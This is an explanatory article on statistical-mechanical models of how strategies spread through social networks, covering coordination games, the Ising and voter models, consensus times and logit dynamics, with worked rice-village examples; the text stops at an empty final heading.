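# Statistical-mechanical models of how strategies spread through social networks

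## What a statistical-mechanical model of social learning is

Statistical-mechanical models of social learning describe mathematically how a practice, technology, word or rule of conduct spreads through a population whose members respond to one another. They use tools from statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives the behaviour of a magnet or a gas from the behaviour of its atoms. Physicists, economists and mathematicians use them to study which practice a population settles on, how long a change takes, and how a population can stay for a very long time with a practice that serves it badly.

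Suppose the thirty households in a village each plant rice by hand. They could switch to a new practice, in which neighbouring households share the hire of a planting machine that none of them could afford alone. Sharing the machine is profitable, but a household that signs up when its neighbours don't loses that season's crop. Whether the village switches depends on which others each household observes and how it responds to what it sees.

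In a model of this village, the households are the agents. A network links the households that deal with each other. An agent's neighbours are the agents it is directly linked to, and its degree is the number of neighbours it has. Each agent uses one strategy at a time, here hand planting or the machine, and earns a payoff from each neighbour that depends on both their strategies. From time to time an agent can reconsider its strategy, and an update rule determines how it chooses. A common rule is the best reply, in which the agent chooses the strategy that would give it the highest payoff if its neighbours kept their current strategies. Weidenholzer (2010), in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, a survey of the game-theoretic work, calls this rule myopic because the agent does not try to forecast what others will do next.

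The remaining ingredient is noise, the chance that an agent does something other than what the rule prescribes. Weidenholzer includes it to account for slips, newcomers who do not know the history of the place, and deliberate experiments. Blume and Durlauf, in *Equilibrium Concepts for Social Interaction Models*, allow a reading in which nobody errs, and choices look random because people have reasons the modeller cannot observe. Some models give every departure from the best reply the same small probability, while others make a departure less likely the more payoff the agent loses by it. The kind of noise can change the predicted long-run outcome.

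### Coordination games and the two kinds of dominance

Suppose two neighbouring households receive the payoffs below. The first number in each cell goes to the household whose choice labels the row, and the second goes to its neighbour.

| | Neighbour plants by hand | Neighbour uses the machine |
|---|---|---|
| **Household plants by hand** | 4, 4 | 3, 0 |
| **Household uses the machine** | 0, 3 | 5, 5 |

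This is a coordination game, in which each player does better by matching the other's strategy. Matching a hand-planting neighbour gives a payoff of 4 instead of 0, and matching a neighbour with the machine gives 5 instead of 3. Weidenholzer's examples include the side of the road people drive on and the choice between text editors that cannot read each other's files. Both ways of matching are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player gains by switching alone. Classical game theory gives no reason to expect one equilibrium over the other, which led game theorists to models of adjustment over time.

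The machine is the payoff-dominant strategy because everyone earns the most when everyone uses it. Hand planting is the risk-dominant strategy because it is the better reply to a neighbour who is equally likely to choose either strategy. Against such a neighbour, hand planting earns (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5 on average, while the machine earns (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5.

In general, let *a* be what two hand planters each earn and *b* what two machine users each earn. Let *c* be the payoff of a hand planter whose neighbour has the machine, and *d* the payoff of a machine user whose neighbour plants by hand. Hand planting is risk-dominant when *a* − *d* is larger than *b* − *c*, that is, when a hand planter loses more by wrongly switching than a machine user does. It is the best reply whenever the share of neighbours who plant by hand exceeds

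*q*\* = (*b* − *c*) / (*a* − *d* + *b* − *c*),

which here is 2/6, or one third. A household with four neighbours therefore takes up the machine only once three of them have it (15 against 13). With two it still does better by hand (14 against 10).

The same strategy can have both kinds of dominance. If a village fund compensated lone adopters, raising the 0 in the table to 3, the machine would become risk-dominant as well, and a household would adopt it once more than a third of its neighbours had. The fund would reduce the loss from adopting early without changing the reward for success. Risk dominance matters because best reply with occasional mistakes generally favours the risk-dominant strategy in the long run, and Weidenholzer points out that a society of such agents may do worse than it could.

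### The vocabulary of physics

Statistical mechanics derives the behaviour of a whole system from simple local rules plus randomness. It starts from the state, a list of what every agent is doing. Thirty households with two options each have 2³⁰ possible states, just over a billion. Following each one is impractical and unnecessary, because the aim is to find the probability of a broad outcome, such as nearly the whole village using the machine.

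The standard example is the Ising model of a magnet, in which each atom is an arrow that points up or down and neighbouring arrows tend to align. Each state of the magnet has an energy, a single number that is lower when more neighbouring pairs agree, and a cold magnet drifts towards low energy. A similar number can be constructed for the two-strategy coordination game. When an agent switches strategy, the number falls by exactly what the agent gains. The state with the lowest number need not be the best for the group. In the rice village, the number is lowest when everyone plants by hand, although everyone would earn more with the machine. Not every game has such a number. Menon, Sasidevan and Sinha (2019), in *Is Life (or at Least Socioeconomic Aspects of It) Just Spin and Games?*, observe that players who each pursue their own payoff, sometimes at the expense of others, do not in general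 lower any common quantity. Games in which they do are called potential games.

Temperature measures how strongly random motion disturbs the arrows, and it corresponds to the noise level in the social model. At zero temperature agents always choose a best reply, and at a very high temperature they choose almost at random. A magnetic field, which favours one direction everywhere, corresponds to an outside influence such as propaganda.

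A phase transition is a qualitative change that follows a small change in some condition, as when water freezes. *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (Castellano, Fortunato and Loreto, 2007) describes the phase transition in the Ising model, where one spin direction prevails across the system below a critical temperature, but only patches of agreement, with no overall majority, exist above it. The social analogue is a population that has a shared custom at one noise level and none at a slightly higher one. Such a sharp break exists only in an infinitely large system, so in a village of thirty the change would be gradual.

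Two further terms describe how a population gets stuck. An absorbing state is one that the population cannot leave. If households never erred, a village where everyone planted by hand would be in one. With noise, the population can leave any state, but this may take an extremely long time. A metastable state is not the long-run outcome but lasts a very long time, like water that stays liquid below its freezing point until a large enough crystal forms. Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, give a social example. Agents sit on a square grid, and each adopts a new behaviour once two of its neighbours have it. A cluster of adopters grows until it fills a rectangle, then stops. If an agent just outside the edge adopts by mistake, the agents beside it have two adopting neighbours each, and a whole new row can follow. Mistakes can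 also shrink the cluster, but beyond a certain size it tends to grow. Economists use the related term lock-in when a population stays with a strategy because it is already common, even though another would be better for all.

### A short history

The idea of a physics of society is in some ways older than statistical physics. Castellano and colleagues write that nineteenth-century thinkers saw regularities in birth rates and crime figures and looked for laws to explain them, and that Maxwell and Boltzmann, who founded the statistical theory of gases, knew of these ideas.

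The Ising model dates from 1920, when Wilhelm Lenz wanted to explain why a magnet loses its magnetism above a certain temperature. His student Ernst Ising solved the case of a single chain of arrows in 1925 and found that it never stays magnetised. In 1944, Lars Onsager proved that the two-dimensional model does have a phase transition, although Lenz and Ising had assumed that sheets and blocks would behave like the chain, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Cartoon Picture of Magnets That Has Transformed Science*. The model did not describe change over time until 1963, when Roy Glauber added a rule under which one arrow at a time may flip (Mullick and Sen, 2025, *Sociophysics models inspired by the Ising model*). This rule matters for social uses because a flipping arrow can represent a person changing their mind.

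Under an even simpler rule, an agent copies a neighbour picked at random. Peter Clifford and Aidan Sudbury studied this rule in 1973 as a model of species competing for territory, and Richard Holley and Thomas Liggett named it the voter model in 1975.

Game theorists arrived at similar mathematics from a different starting point. In 1993 Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, added rare mistakes to simple adjustment rules and found that these mistakes select one convention in the long run. Lawrence Blume's *The statistical mechanics of strategic interaction* (1993) placed the players on a grid and explicitly used statistical physics. Glenn Ellison studied how long play would take to reach the long-run convention.

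In *How Can Statistical Mechanics Contribute to Social Science?*, Durlauf (1999) made a general case for using statistical mechanics to study social behaviour. He granted that people, who have purposes, are hardly like atoms. But the models of individual choice that economists already used have the same mathematical form as models of magnets, so adopting the mathematics doesn't require giving up the assumption that people are rational. A physicist can take as given the probability that an atom points up when its neighbours do, but a social scientist has to derive the corresponding probability for people from their aims and beliefs. Otherwise, social scientists can't predict how people will react when, for example, a government changes its policy.

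In 2007, Castellano and fellow physicists called any model of social agents a huge simplification and complained that theory had far outrun evidence. They defended such models by appealing to universality, the finding that many large-scale features of a system do not depend on the details of its parts. This defence is reasonable for broad questions, such as whether agreement forms at all, but less helpful for questions about one particular village. The evidence has since improved. In *Opinion dynamics* (2025), Starnini, Baumann and colleagues credit a surge of behavioural data for much of the field's recent progress.

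### Three questions about the outcome

People can easily confuse the most likely state in the very long run with the state a population reaches first, or confuse either state with how long a change takes.

Suppose every household in the rice village deals with every other, and each occasionally makes a mistake. About ten households must err at nearly the same time to tip the village from using the machine back to hand planting, and about twenty to tip it the other way. Both switches will happen eventually, but if mistakes are rare, the switch to hand planting is far more frequent, so over a long enough period the village spends nearly all its time planting by hand. It does not settle there permanently, however. Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision*, stresses that under persistent noise the population keeps leaving its favoured state, however rarely.

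The state a population reaches first depends on where it starts. Blume works out a case in which agents make no mistakes. Each agent on a grid has four neighbours, and the risk-dominant strategy is so attractive that it is the best reply whenever at least one neighbour uses it. Initially, only one agent uses the strategy. If that agent reconsiders before any of its neighbours, it abandons the strategy because none of them uses it, and the strategy dies out. If a neighbour reconsiders first, it adopts the strategy. Each of the two then has a neighbour using the strategy, so neither switches back, and the strategy spreads to everyone. Each of the five agents is equally likely to be the first of the five to reconsider, so the strategy takes over with probability 4/5 and dies out with probability 1/5.

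Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, studied how long a change takes. He found that in a large population where anyone may meet anyone, history largely determines what people do, because the forces that favour the risk-dominant strategy work too slowly to matter. Where people deal with only a few neighbours, those forces may well decide the outcome. Blume reports that convergence is faster when everyone interacts with everyone. This looks like the reverse of Ellison's result, but the two are compatible because Blume's agents never err, so they can settle into a convention but never escape from one. A well-mixed population can settle quickly on the wrong convention and then stay there for a very long time.

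### Known and unknown payoffs

The households in the rice village know what the machine is worth, but its worth depends on their neighbours. Suppose instead that they are considering a new variety of seed. Nobody knows its yield, which does not depend on what grows in the next field. The neighbours now matter because their harvests are evidence of the yield. One good harvest next door may persuade a household that would have ignored ten neighbours who had only sown the seed.

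Young (2009), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, makes a similar distinction between contagion, in which people adopt an innovation after contact with an adopter; social thresholds, in which they adopt once enough others have; and social learning, in which they adopt once they have seen enough evidence that the innovation works. The rice village fits the threshold description, with a threshold of two thirds, and only the seed village is learning in this narrow sense.

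The difference can show up in the curve of adoption over time. Young proves that under contagion, adoption cannot speed up once half the population has adopted, however much people differ in their exposure, although it can under thresholds or learning. A late acceleration is therefore evidence against pure contagion, but he warns that such curves cannot replace data on individuals. His results assume that people meet at random, and a fixed network complicates them.

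### The networks

A few kinds of network recur throughout this literature.

- In a complete network every agent has a link to every other. Only the overall share of each strategy then matters, and the mean-field approximation, which replaces an agent's actual neighbours by the population average, works well.
- In a ring the agents stand in a circle, with links to the nearest one or the nearest few on either side.
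- A lattice is a regular grid, for example a chessboard on which each square has links to the four squares that share an edge with it.
- In a random regular network every agent has the same degree, but chance decides who the neighbours are.
- A small-world network is a ring or lattice with some random long-distance links. An agent's neighbours are still often neighbours of each other, yet a short chain of links joins almost any two agents.
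- In a hub-dominated network a few agents have very many links and most have few. Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert grow one by adding agents one at a time and letting each newcomer prefer partners who already have many links.

In a network with hubs, unlike a more even one, the order in which two agents are picked can change the result, as Castellano and colleagues point out. An agent picked at random probably has few links, but a random neighbour of that agent is likely to have more, because well-connected agents are neighbours to so many others. If the agent picked first copies the neighbour, hubs are therefore copied more often than they copy, and the reverse holds if the neighbour copies the agent.

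## Copying a random neighbour: the voter model

Unlike the households in the rice village, agents in the voter model do not consider payoffs when choosing a strategy. At each step, a randomly chosen agent picks one of its neighbours at random and adopts that neighbour's strategy. Liggett (1997), in *Stochastic Models of Interacting Systems*, notes that Clifford and Sudbury introduced the rule independently of his own work with Holley.

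A household that copies a random neighbour adopts the machine with probability equal to the share of its neighbours who use it. With four neighbours, that probability is 1/4 when one uses the machine and 3/4 when three do, whereas under best reply the household waits until three use it. *Reality Inspired Voter Models* (Redner, 2018) compares the voter model with the Ising model on a lattice. Agents in the Ising model tend to join the local majority, which keeps patches of agreement compact and hard to break up. The voter model has no such tendency, and the edges of its patches wander.

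Once everyone uses the same strategy, nobody has anything else to copy, so the unanimous states are absorbing. In a finite connected population, some sequence of copying events leads from any other state to unanimity, so the population eventually reaches it.

### Which strategy takes over

In a population of *N* agents, Ann uses the machine and her neighbour Bob plants by hand. Bob has a 1/*N* chance of being the agent who reconsiders in the next step, and then a 1/*k*(Bob) chance of picking Ann, where *k* is an agent's degree, or number of neighbours. He therefore copies her with probability 1/*N* × 1/*k*(Bob), and she copies him with probability 1/*N* × 1/*k*(Ann). If their degrees are equal, these probabilities are equal and the expected number of machine users stays the same. If Ann has more neighbours than Bob, he is more likely to copy her than she is to copy him, so the expected number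 of machine users rises.

Now count each agent by its degree instead of as one. Bob's conversion adds *k*(Bob) to the machine's total and Ann's removes *k*(Ann). Multiplied by their probabilities, both come to exactly 1/*N*, whatever the degrees. The same cancellation holds on every link, so the degree-weighted share

ω = (sum of the degrees of agents using the strategy) / (sum of all degrees)

is constant on average. Suchecki, Eguíluz and San Miguel, in *Conservation laws for the voter model in complex networks*, found this conserved quantity, and it settles which strategy wins. In any single run ω drifts up and down until it reaches 1 or 0. Its average at the end is then the probability that the strategy takes over, and this must equal the value of ω at the start. Suppose the degrees of the thirty households add up to 120. A lone machine user with eight neighbours converts the village with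 probability 8/120, or one in fifteen. With two neighbours the probability is one in sixty.

An extreme case is a star, in which one hub is linked to 100 leaves that have no other links. The hub has degree 100 and each leaf has degree 1, so the degrees add up to 200. If only the hub uses a strategy, ω is 100/200, and the strategy takes over with probability 1/2 even though all 100 leaves use the other one.

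Sood, Antal and Redner (2007), in *Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks*, compare the voter model with a rule in which the random agent imposes its strategy on a random neighbour. Ann now converts Bob with probability 1/*N* × 1/*k*(Ann), and the changes cancel only if each agent is weighted by 1 divided by its degree. The hub has weight 1/100 and the leaves have a total weight of 100, so a strategy held only by the hub wins with probability 1/10,001. Under a third rule, the agent at a random end of a random link copies the agent at the other end, and all agents have equal weight.

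| Update rule | Weight of an agent | Strategy held only by the hub wins | Strategy held only by one leaf wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a random neighbour | Degree | 1/2 | 1/200 |
| Random end of a random link copies the other | 1 | 1/101 | 1/101 |
| Impose on a random neighbour | 1/degree | 1/10,001 | About 1/100 |

The star illustrates the reason. When agents copy, a leaf can only copy the hub, and the hub itself reconsiders just once in 101 steps on average. When agents impose, an average of 100 steps in 101 begin with a leaf, which then overwrites the hub's strategy. To identify the influential people in a community, one therefore has to know both who knows whom and whether people copy others or impose their own ways on them.

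### Tracing strategies backwards

Suppose a household uses the machine today because it copied a neighbour last week, who had copied someone else the month before. Tracing these copies back in time gives a path through the network. The path stays at an agent until it reaches the last time that agent copied, then moves to the neighbour it copied. Because each agent chooses that neighbour at random, the path is a random walk.

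Suppose one such walk starts from every agent. When two walks reach the same agent at the same moment, they share the same earlier history, so they merge and continue as one. Mathematicians call these coalescing random walks. Once all the walks have merged, every agent's current strategy descends from a single agent, so everyone agrees. Holley and Liggett (1975), in *Ergodic Theorems for Weakly Interacting Infinite Systems and the Voter Model*, used this kind of correspondence to work out the model's long-run behaviour completely.

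Capannoli and den Hollander (2024) explain in *Interacting Particle Systems on Random Graphs* that if all agents begin with different strategies, the time to consensus has the same distribution as the time the walks need to merge. With only two strategies, agreement can come sooner, since separate lines may lead back to agents who started with the same one. If each agent starts with the machine with probability *u*, independently of the others, the mean consensus time is still at least 2*u*(1 − *u*) times the mean merging time, or half the mean merging time when *u* is 1/2.

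The walks also explain the degree weights. After a long time, the probability that a random walk is at a given agent is proportional to that agent's degree, because the walk can arrive through any of the agent's links. The common ancestor is therefore more likely to be a well-connected agent.

On an infinite lattice, the outcome depends on the number of dimensions. Liggett explains that two random walks on a line or a flat grid are certain to meet, so any two agents eventually agree and the population sorts itself into ever larger regions of one strategy. In three or more dimensions, two walks may never meet, and both strategies survive. Real populations are finite and must end in agreement, but he adds that a large system may behave like an infinite one for as long as anyone observes it.

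### How long agreement takes

Count *N* steps as one round, so that each agent reconsiders once per round on average. In a complete network, the share *x* of machine users rises by 1/*N* in a step with probability *x*(1 − *x*) and falls by 1/*N* with the same probability. From this Sood and colleagues derive the mean time to consensus:

*T*(*x*) = *N* [ *x* ln(1/*x*) + (1 − *x*) ln(1/(1 − *x*)) ] rounds.

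From an even split, this is *N* ln 2, or about 693 rounds for a thousand agents. From a single adopter, the mean is about eight rounds, because the new strategy nearly always dies out quickly. In the one case in a thousand where it takes over, this takes about a thousand rounds.

On lattices, the mean consensus time grows as *N*² in one dimension, as *N* ln *N* in two and as *N* in three or more. For a million agents, ignoring constant factors, that means a trillion rounds on a ring, fourteen million on a flat grid and one million on a three-dimensional grid. The ring is so slow because random walks on it take very long to meet. *On the coalescence time of reversible random walks* (2010) shows that, on a network of any shape, the mean consensus time is at most a fixed multiple of the longest average time a random walk takes to get from one agent to another.

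Hubs speed things up. Sood and Redner, in *Voter Model on Heterogeneous Graphs*, showed that for unequal degrees the formula for the complete network still holds, with ω in place of *x* and with *N* replaced by an effective population size

*N*(eff) = *N* × (mean degree)² / (mean of the squared degrees).

If 900 of 1,000 agents have 4 neighbours and the other 100 have 44, the mean degree is 8 and the mean squared degree is 208. The effective size is then 1,000 × 64/208, or about 308, and consensus from an even split in ω takes about 213 rounds. If everyone had 8 neighbours, the formula would give 693 rounds.

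The derivation assumes that the degrees of neighbours are unrelated, which is often false in real networks. Sood and colleagues tested this assumption by simulating networks that grow agent by agent, in which neighbours' degrees are related. Consensus times were within 15% of those on networks without such a relation. In one run on a hub-dominated network of 200,000 agents, they started the well-connected agents on one strategy and everybody else on the other. Within two rounds, each strategy was about as common among agents of high degree as among those of low degree. Consensus followed after 1,742 rounds, whereas on a complete network of that size it would take about 139,000 rounds from an even split. Like influence, the speed of consensus depends on the order of copying. If agents impose their strategies instead, the time grows in proportion to *N* even on most hub-dominated networks.

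### Spontaneous switching and agents who never change

Most large populations never agree on anything completely, and two small changes to the rule are enough to prevent consensus. In the noisy voter model, an agent who reconsiders sometimes ignores its neighbours. Say that it tosses a coin between the two strategies with a small probability ε and copies otherwise. A unanimous population then no longer stays unanimous. In a large complete network the share *x* has a long-run distribution proportional to

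[*x*(1 − *x*)]^(ε*N*/2 − 1),

which statisticians call a beta distribution. Its shape changes at ε = 2/*N*. Below that value, the population spends most of its time near unanimity and now and then swings from one strategy to the other. Above it, mixed states near one half are the most common. For a thousand agents the dividing line is one coin toss in 500 decisions, so a very low noise level is enough to keep a large population divided.

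The economist Alan Kirman used this mechanism in 1993 to explain how ants choose between two equally good sources of food. Most of the colony crowds at one source for a while and later shifts to the other, although the food has not changed. He suggested that traders in financial markets might swing between opinions in the same way.

*The Noisy Voter-Exclusion Process* (Jung, 2003) shows, for a broader class of models, that tracing backwards still works with noise. Each line of descent now stops at the most recent coin toss, and two agents whose lines stop without merging may disagree. Researchers also use noisy voter processes to bound how long a better strategy takes to spread.

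The other change is to add agents who never switch, whom researchers on naming games call a committed minority. One such agent eventually converts everyone else, because tracing back who copied whom always ends at that agent. Two with opposite strategies make consensus impossible. In a large complete network with one on each side, every split of the remaining agents is equally likely in the long run, whether there are a thousand of them or a million. With ten on each side, the split stays closer to even, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. With three on one side and one on the other, the strategy backed by three has an average share of three quarters.

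Agents who are merely slow to switch cannot prevent consensus, but they delay it and make their initial strategy more likely to win. Redner shows that, when all agents have the same number of neighbours, each agent's influence on the outcome is inversely proportional to its switching rate. Suppose ten agents in a hundred switch at a hundredth of the normal rate. If a normal agent has weight 1, the ten slow agents have a total weight of 1,000 and the other ninety have a total weight of 90. A strategy that initially only the ten slow agents use therefore takes over with probability 92%.

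### Agreement without merit, and the evidence from elections

If ten of thirty equally connected households own the machine and all thirty copy at random, the whole village ends up with the machine with probability one third. The probability would be the same if the machine paid a hundred times as much, or if it ruined the crop. A population can therefore reach full agreement on a strategy with no merit, so agreement alone is poor evidence that a practice is good. Chance can still determine the outcome when copying slightly favours the better strategy. Sood and colleagues find that a small advantage hardly matters while it is well below 1/*N*(eff), where *N*(eff) is the effective population size. Hubs lower *N*(eff), so they widen the range of advantages that hardly matter.

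Whether people actually copy like this is a separate question. *Is the Voter Model a model for voters?* (Fernández-Gracia, Suchecki and colleagues, 2013) compared a noisy voter model with US presidential election results from 1980 to 2012. A party's average vote share changed between elections, but the spread across counties stayed almost constant, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. Nearby counties also voted alike, and the similarity decreased slowly, with the logarithm of the distance between them.

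Their simulated agents live in one county and may work in another, in numbers taken from the census. Half of an agent's contacts are at home and half at work, and it copies them with occasional errors. The researchers chose the noise level to match the spread across counties in the data, and the number of rounds between elections to match how far counties drifted over time. The model also reproduced the way counties resemble each other less with distance, which the researchers had not used to fit it. Starting from the 2000 results, they simulated the 2004 election and compared each county's predicted departure from the national average with the real one. The ratio of the two lay between 0.6 and 1.5 for 80% of counties, and between 0.9 and 1.1 for 80% of congressional districts.

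Studies of other elections use different versions of the model. A review, *Opinion dynamics in social networks* (2022), reports that the beta distribution of the noisy voter model explains vote shares in three Lithuanian parliamentary elections. For Japan, *Mean Field Voter Model of Election to the House of Representatives* (2017) argues that a model in which anyone can be swayed is too simple for real elections, so it divides the electorate into fixed supporters of a party and floating voters who copy others.

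Fernández-Gracia and colleagues say that their model cannot predict who wins, because it describes only local departures from the national average. Explaining the average would require further elements such as the mass media. The noise term stands for everything other than contact between people, including local news and individual judgement. Counties change slowly, so a forecast of no change since 2000 might have done nearly as well as the model's forecast for 2004. For large populations, the model reduces to an equation in which opinion diffuses between counties with some random disturbance. Earlier models of elections led to the same kind of equation, so a good fit supports the idea that opinion spreads through local and commuting contacts but can't show that individual voters copy a random acquaintance.

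## Noisy best response in a coordination game: the Ising model

In Lawrence Blume's 1993 paper, *The statistical mechanics of strategic interaction*, agents usually choose the strategy with the higher payoff, unlike agents in the voter model, who ignore payoffs. The more payoff they would lose by making a mistake, the less often they make it. With this rule, a coordination game on a network becomes the Ising model of a magnet, and the long-run probability of every state has an explicit formula.

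The agents sit on a lattice, and each earns the sum of the payoffs from its neighbours. In Blume's description, each agent has an alarm clock that rings at random moments, once per unit of time on average. When it rings, the agent looks at its neighbours' current strategies and chooses its own, which it keeps until the next ring. No two clocks ring at the same moment, so agents revise their strategies one at a time.

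The choice follows the logit response, in which an agent picks each strategy with probability proportional to exp(β × its payoff). With two strategies, only the difference in payoff matters. If hand planting would earn a household *D* more than the machine, the household chooses the machine with probability

1 / (1 + exp(β*D*)).

For a household in the rice village with four neighbours, this gives the following probabilities.

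| Neighbours with the machine | Payoff from hand planting | Payoff from the machine | Chooses the machine, β = 0.5 | Chooses the machine, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0 | 0.03% | Almost never |
| 1 | 15 | 5 | 0.7% | Almost never |
| 2 | 14 | 10 | 12% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 13 | 15 | 73% | 98% |
| 4 | 12 | 20 | 98% | Almost always |

The noise level, the counterpart of temperature, is 1/β. The value of β is meaningful only relative to the units of payoff. Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2018), in *Mixing Time and Stationary Expected Social Welfare of Logit Dynamics*, point out that doubling all payoffs has the same effect as doubling β, whereas adding a constant to an agent's payoffs changes nothing. The rule is much older than its use in games. Blume (1995), in *Population Games*, traces this kind of random choice to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927. Whether people err in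 this pattern is a question for experiments.

### One number for the whole population

The derivation of the formula starts from the potential, a single function of everyone's choices that changes by exactly what a switching agent gains. For two neighbouring households it takes these values:

- 4 if both plant by hand,
- 2 if both use the machine,
- 0 if they differ.

If a household's neighbour plants by hand, the household gains 4 − 0 = 4 by switching from the machine to hand planting, and the potential rises from 0 to 4. If the neighbour uses the machine, the household gains 5 − 3 = 2 by switching to the machine, and the potential rises from 0 to 2. In general, the potential is *a* − *d* when both plant by hand and *b* − *c* when both use the machine. It therefore measures what a household would lose by switching away from the strategy it shares with its neighbour, rather than the payoffs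 the two households receive.

The values on all the links in the village add up to a single sum. When one household switches, only the values on its own links change, each by what the household gains from that neighbour. The sum therefore changes by the household's total gain. This is true for a network of any shape.

To find out whether a game has a potential, it is enough to check short round trips in which Ann switches, then Bob switches, then Ann switches back, then Bob switches back. Everyone ends where they started, so any potential must return to its starting value, and the four gains must add up to zero. If Ann and Bob begin as hand planters, Ann loses 4 by switching to the machine, Bob gains 2 by doing the same, Ann loses 2 by switching back, and Bob gains 4 by switching back, for a total of zero.

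### Detailed balance and the Gibbs distribution

Let *x* and *y* be two states of the village that differ only in Ann's strategy, with potentials *P*(*x*) and *P*(*y*). Ann's payoffs in the two states differ by *P*(*y*) − *P*(*x*). If her clock rings in state *x*, the logit response therefore takes the village to *y* with probability

exp(β*P*(*y*)) / [exp(β*P*(*x*)) + exp(β*P*(*y*))].

For the move from *y* to *x*, the denominator is the same and the numerator is exp(β*P*(*x*)).

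Now suppose that the probability of finding the village in any state is proportional to exp(β × its potential). To get the traffic from *x* to *y*, multiply the probability of being in *x* by the probability of the move. The result is proportional to

exp(β*P*(*x*)) × exp(β*P*(*y*)) / [exp(β*P*(*x*)) + exp(β*P*(*y*))],

and the traffic from *y* to *x* gives the same expression. This equality is detailed balance. Every pair of states exchanges equal traffic, so no state gains or loses probability, and the distribution stays as it is. Since mistakes can take the village from any state to any other, there is only one such distribution, and the village approaches it from every starting point. The long-run probability of a state is therefore

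π(*x*) = exp(β*P*(*x*)) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the sum of exp(β × potential) over all states, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Physicists put a minus sign in front of the potential, call it the energy, and know the result as the Gibbs distribution.

Blume also proves the converse, that detailed balance holds under logit choice only if the game has a potential. Economists had been borrowing models of this type from physics since the 1970s, but *Exact Solution of Spatial and Network Logit Games* (Konno and Ioannides, 2018) credits Blume with recognising that the Gibbs distribution can describe people who choose by the logit rule.

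Detailed balance makes the process reversible once it has reached its long-run distribution, as Blume and Durlauf note. An observer could test this, because a film of the village would have the same statistics whether it ran forwards or backwards. The Gibbs distribution also implies that anyone who knows what a household's neighbours are doing learns nothing more about that household from the rest of the village.

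### Coupling and bias

Montanari and Saberi write the energy in the form familiar from magnets. Let *x*ᵢ be +1 if agent *i* uses the risk-dominant strategy and −1 if it uses the other. Then

*H* = −Σ *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ − Σ *h*ᵢ*x*ᵢ,

where the first sum runs over all links and the second over all agents.

The first sum is the coupling. A link between matching agents contributes −1 to the energy and a link between differing agents +1, so each mismatch that disappears lowers the energy by 2. The second sum is the bias. It plays the part of a magnetic field, and its strength for agent *i* is

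*h*ᵢ = (degree of *i*) × [(*a* − *d*) − (*b* − *c*)] / [(*a* − *d*) + (*b* − *c*)].

In the rice village this bias is one third of the degree, or 4/3 for a household with four neighbours. This reproduces the threshold of three machine users out of four. With two machine users, the neighbours' influences cancel and the bias determines the choice, while with three, the neighbours contribute a total of −2, which outweighs 4/3. One unit of energy corresponds to [(*a* − *d*) + (*b* − *c*)]/4 units of payoff, here 1.5, so the β used with *H* is 1.5 times the β in the logit rule.

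Neither term depends on how *a* compares with *b*. Suppose that every machine also drained the fields around it, raising each neighbour's payoff by 100 however that neighbour planted. Two machine users would then earn 105 each, and two hand planters would still earn 4 each. But *b* and *c* would rise by the same amount, so *b* − *c* would still be 2. The long-run probability of every state would not change, because a household deciding whether to switch does not count what its machine would do for the neighbours.

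### Two linked agents

Suppose two linked agents earn 2 each if both use strategy A, 1 each if both use B, and nothing if they differ. The potential is then 2, 1 or 0. At β = 1 the weights of the four states are e² ≈ 7.39, e ≈ 2.72, 1 and 1, which add up to about 12.11. Dividing each weight by this total gives the probabilities in the middle row.

| β | Both on A | Both on B | Each of the two mismatches |
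|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

At β = 1, an agent whose partner uses A chooses B with probability 0.12. The probability flow from "both on A" to the state in which only the first agent uses B is 0.61 × ½ × 0.12, where 0.61 is the stationary probability of "both on A" and ½ is the chance that the first agent is the one to revise. The flow back is 0.083 × ½ × 0.88, where 0.083 is the stationary probability of the second state. Both flows are about 0.036, as detailed balance requires.

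In this game A is both risk-dominant and payoff-dominant, so less noise leads to higher payoffs. But in the rice village, less noise favors hand planting, even though both households would earn more with the machine. For two households, the potentials are 4 for hand planting and 2 for the machine. At β = 1 both plant by hand 85% of the time and both use the machine 12% of the time. At β = 3 both plant by hand 99.8% of the time.

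### What falling noise selects

In a larger village, hand planting is favored much more strongly. With 60 links, the potential is 240 when everyone plants by hand and 120 when everyone uses the machine, so the first state is exp(120β) times as likely as the second, or about 10²⁶ times at β = 0.5. Blume shows that the shape of the network does not affect which state becomes most likely as noise falls. Each link has its highest value when both ends use the risk-dominant strategy, so the potential is highest when everyone uses it.

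This independence from shape is special to coordination. If neighbours gain by differing, as two shops might by selling different goods, every pair of neighbours can differ in a network of a hub and four leaves. But among three agents who are all neighbours of one another, at least two must choose the same strategy, and six states tie for the highest potential.

In *Statistical Mechanics of Spatial Evolutionary Games*, Miȩkisz studies how population size, as well as noise, affects which equilibria are stable. In a village of a thousand households with four neighbours each and β = 0.25, a household surrounded by hand planters still chooses the machine about 2% of the time, so about twenty households will usually be using it. The state in which every household plants by hand is the most likely single state, yet the village is almost never in it. For a large population, it is therefore more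 useful to predict the share of agents using each strategy than to predict unanimity.

Auletta and colleagues compare the agents' long-run average payoff with what they would earn in the worst Nash equilibrium. In a two-player coordination game whose two equilibria have different payoffs, the average is at least as high as the worst equilibrium's payoff once β is large enough. For two rice households, the worst equilibrium is hand planting, which pays each of them 4. Their average exceeds 4 once β is above about 0.8, peaks at about 4.04 near β = 1.2, and then falls back towards 4 as β increases. A little noise helps because it occasionally moves the pair to the machine, but the average remains far below the 5 that each could earn by staying there.

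In their OR game, each of *n* players loses one unit unless all of them choose 0. With thirty players, there is one good state and more than a billion bad ones. The good state has the higher potential, but at moderate noise the bad states are together more probable because there are so many of them. The good state gets more than half the probability only when β exceeds about 20.8, and above that threshold the number of steps needed to approach the long-run distribution grows at least in proportion to 2ⁿ. In a related paper, Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues argue that a long-run distribution is less appealing as a prediction when a population takes that long to reach it.

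### More links, fewer mistakes

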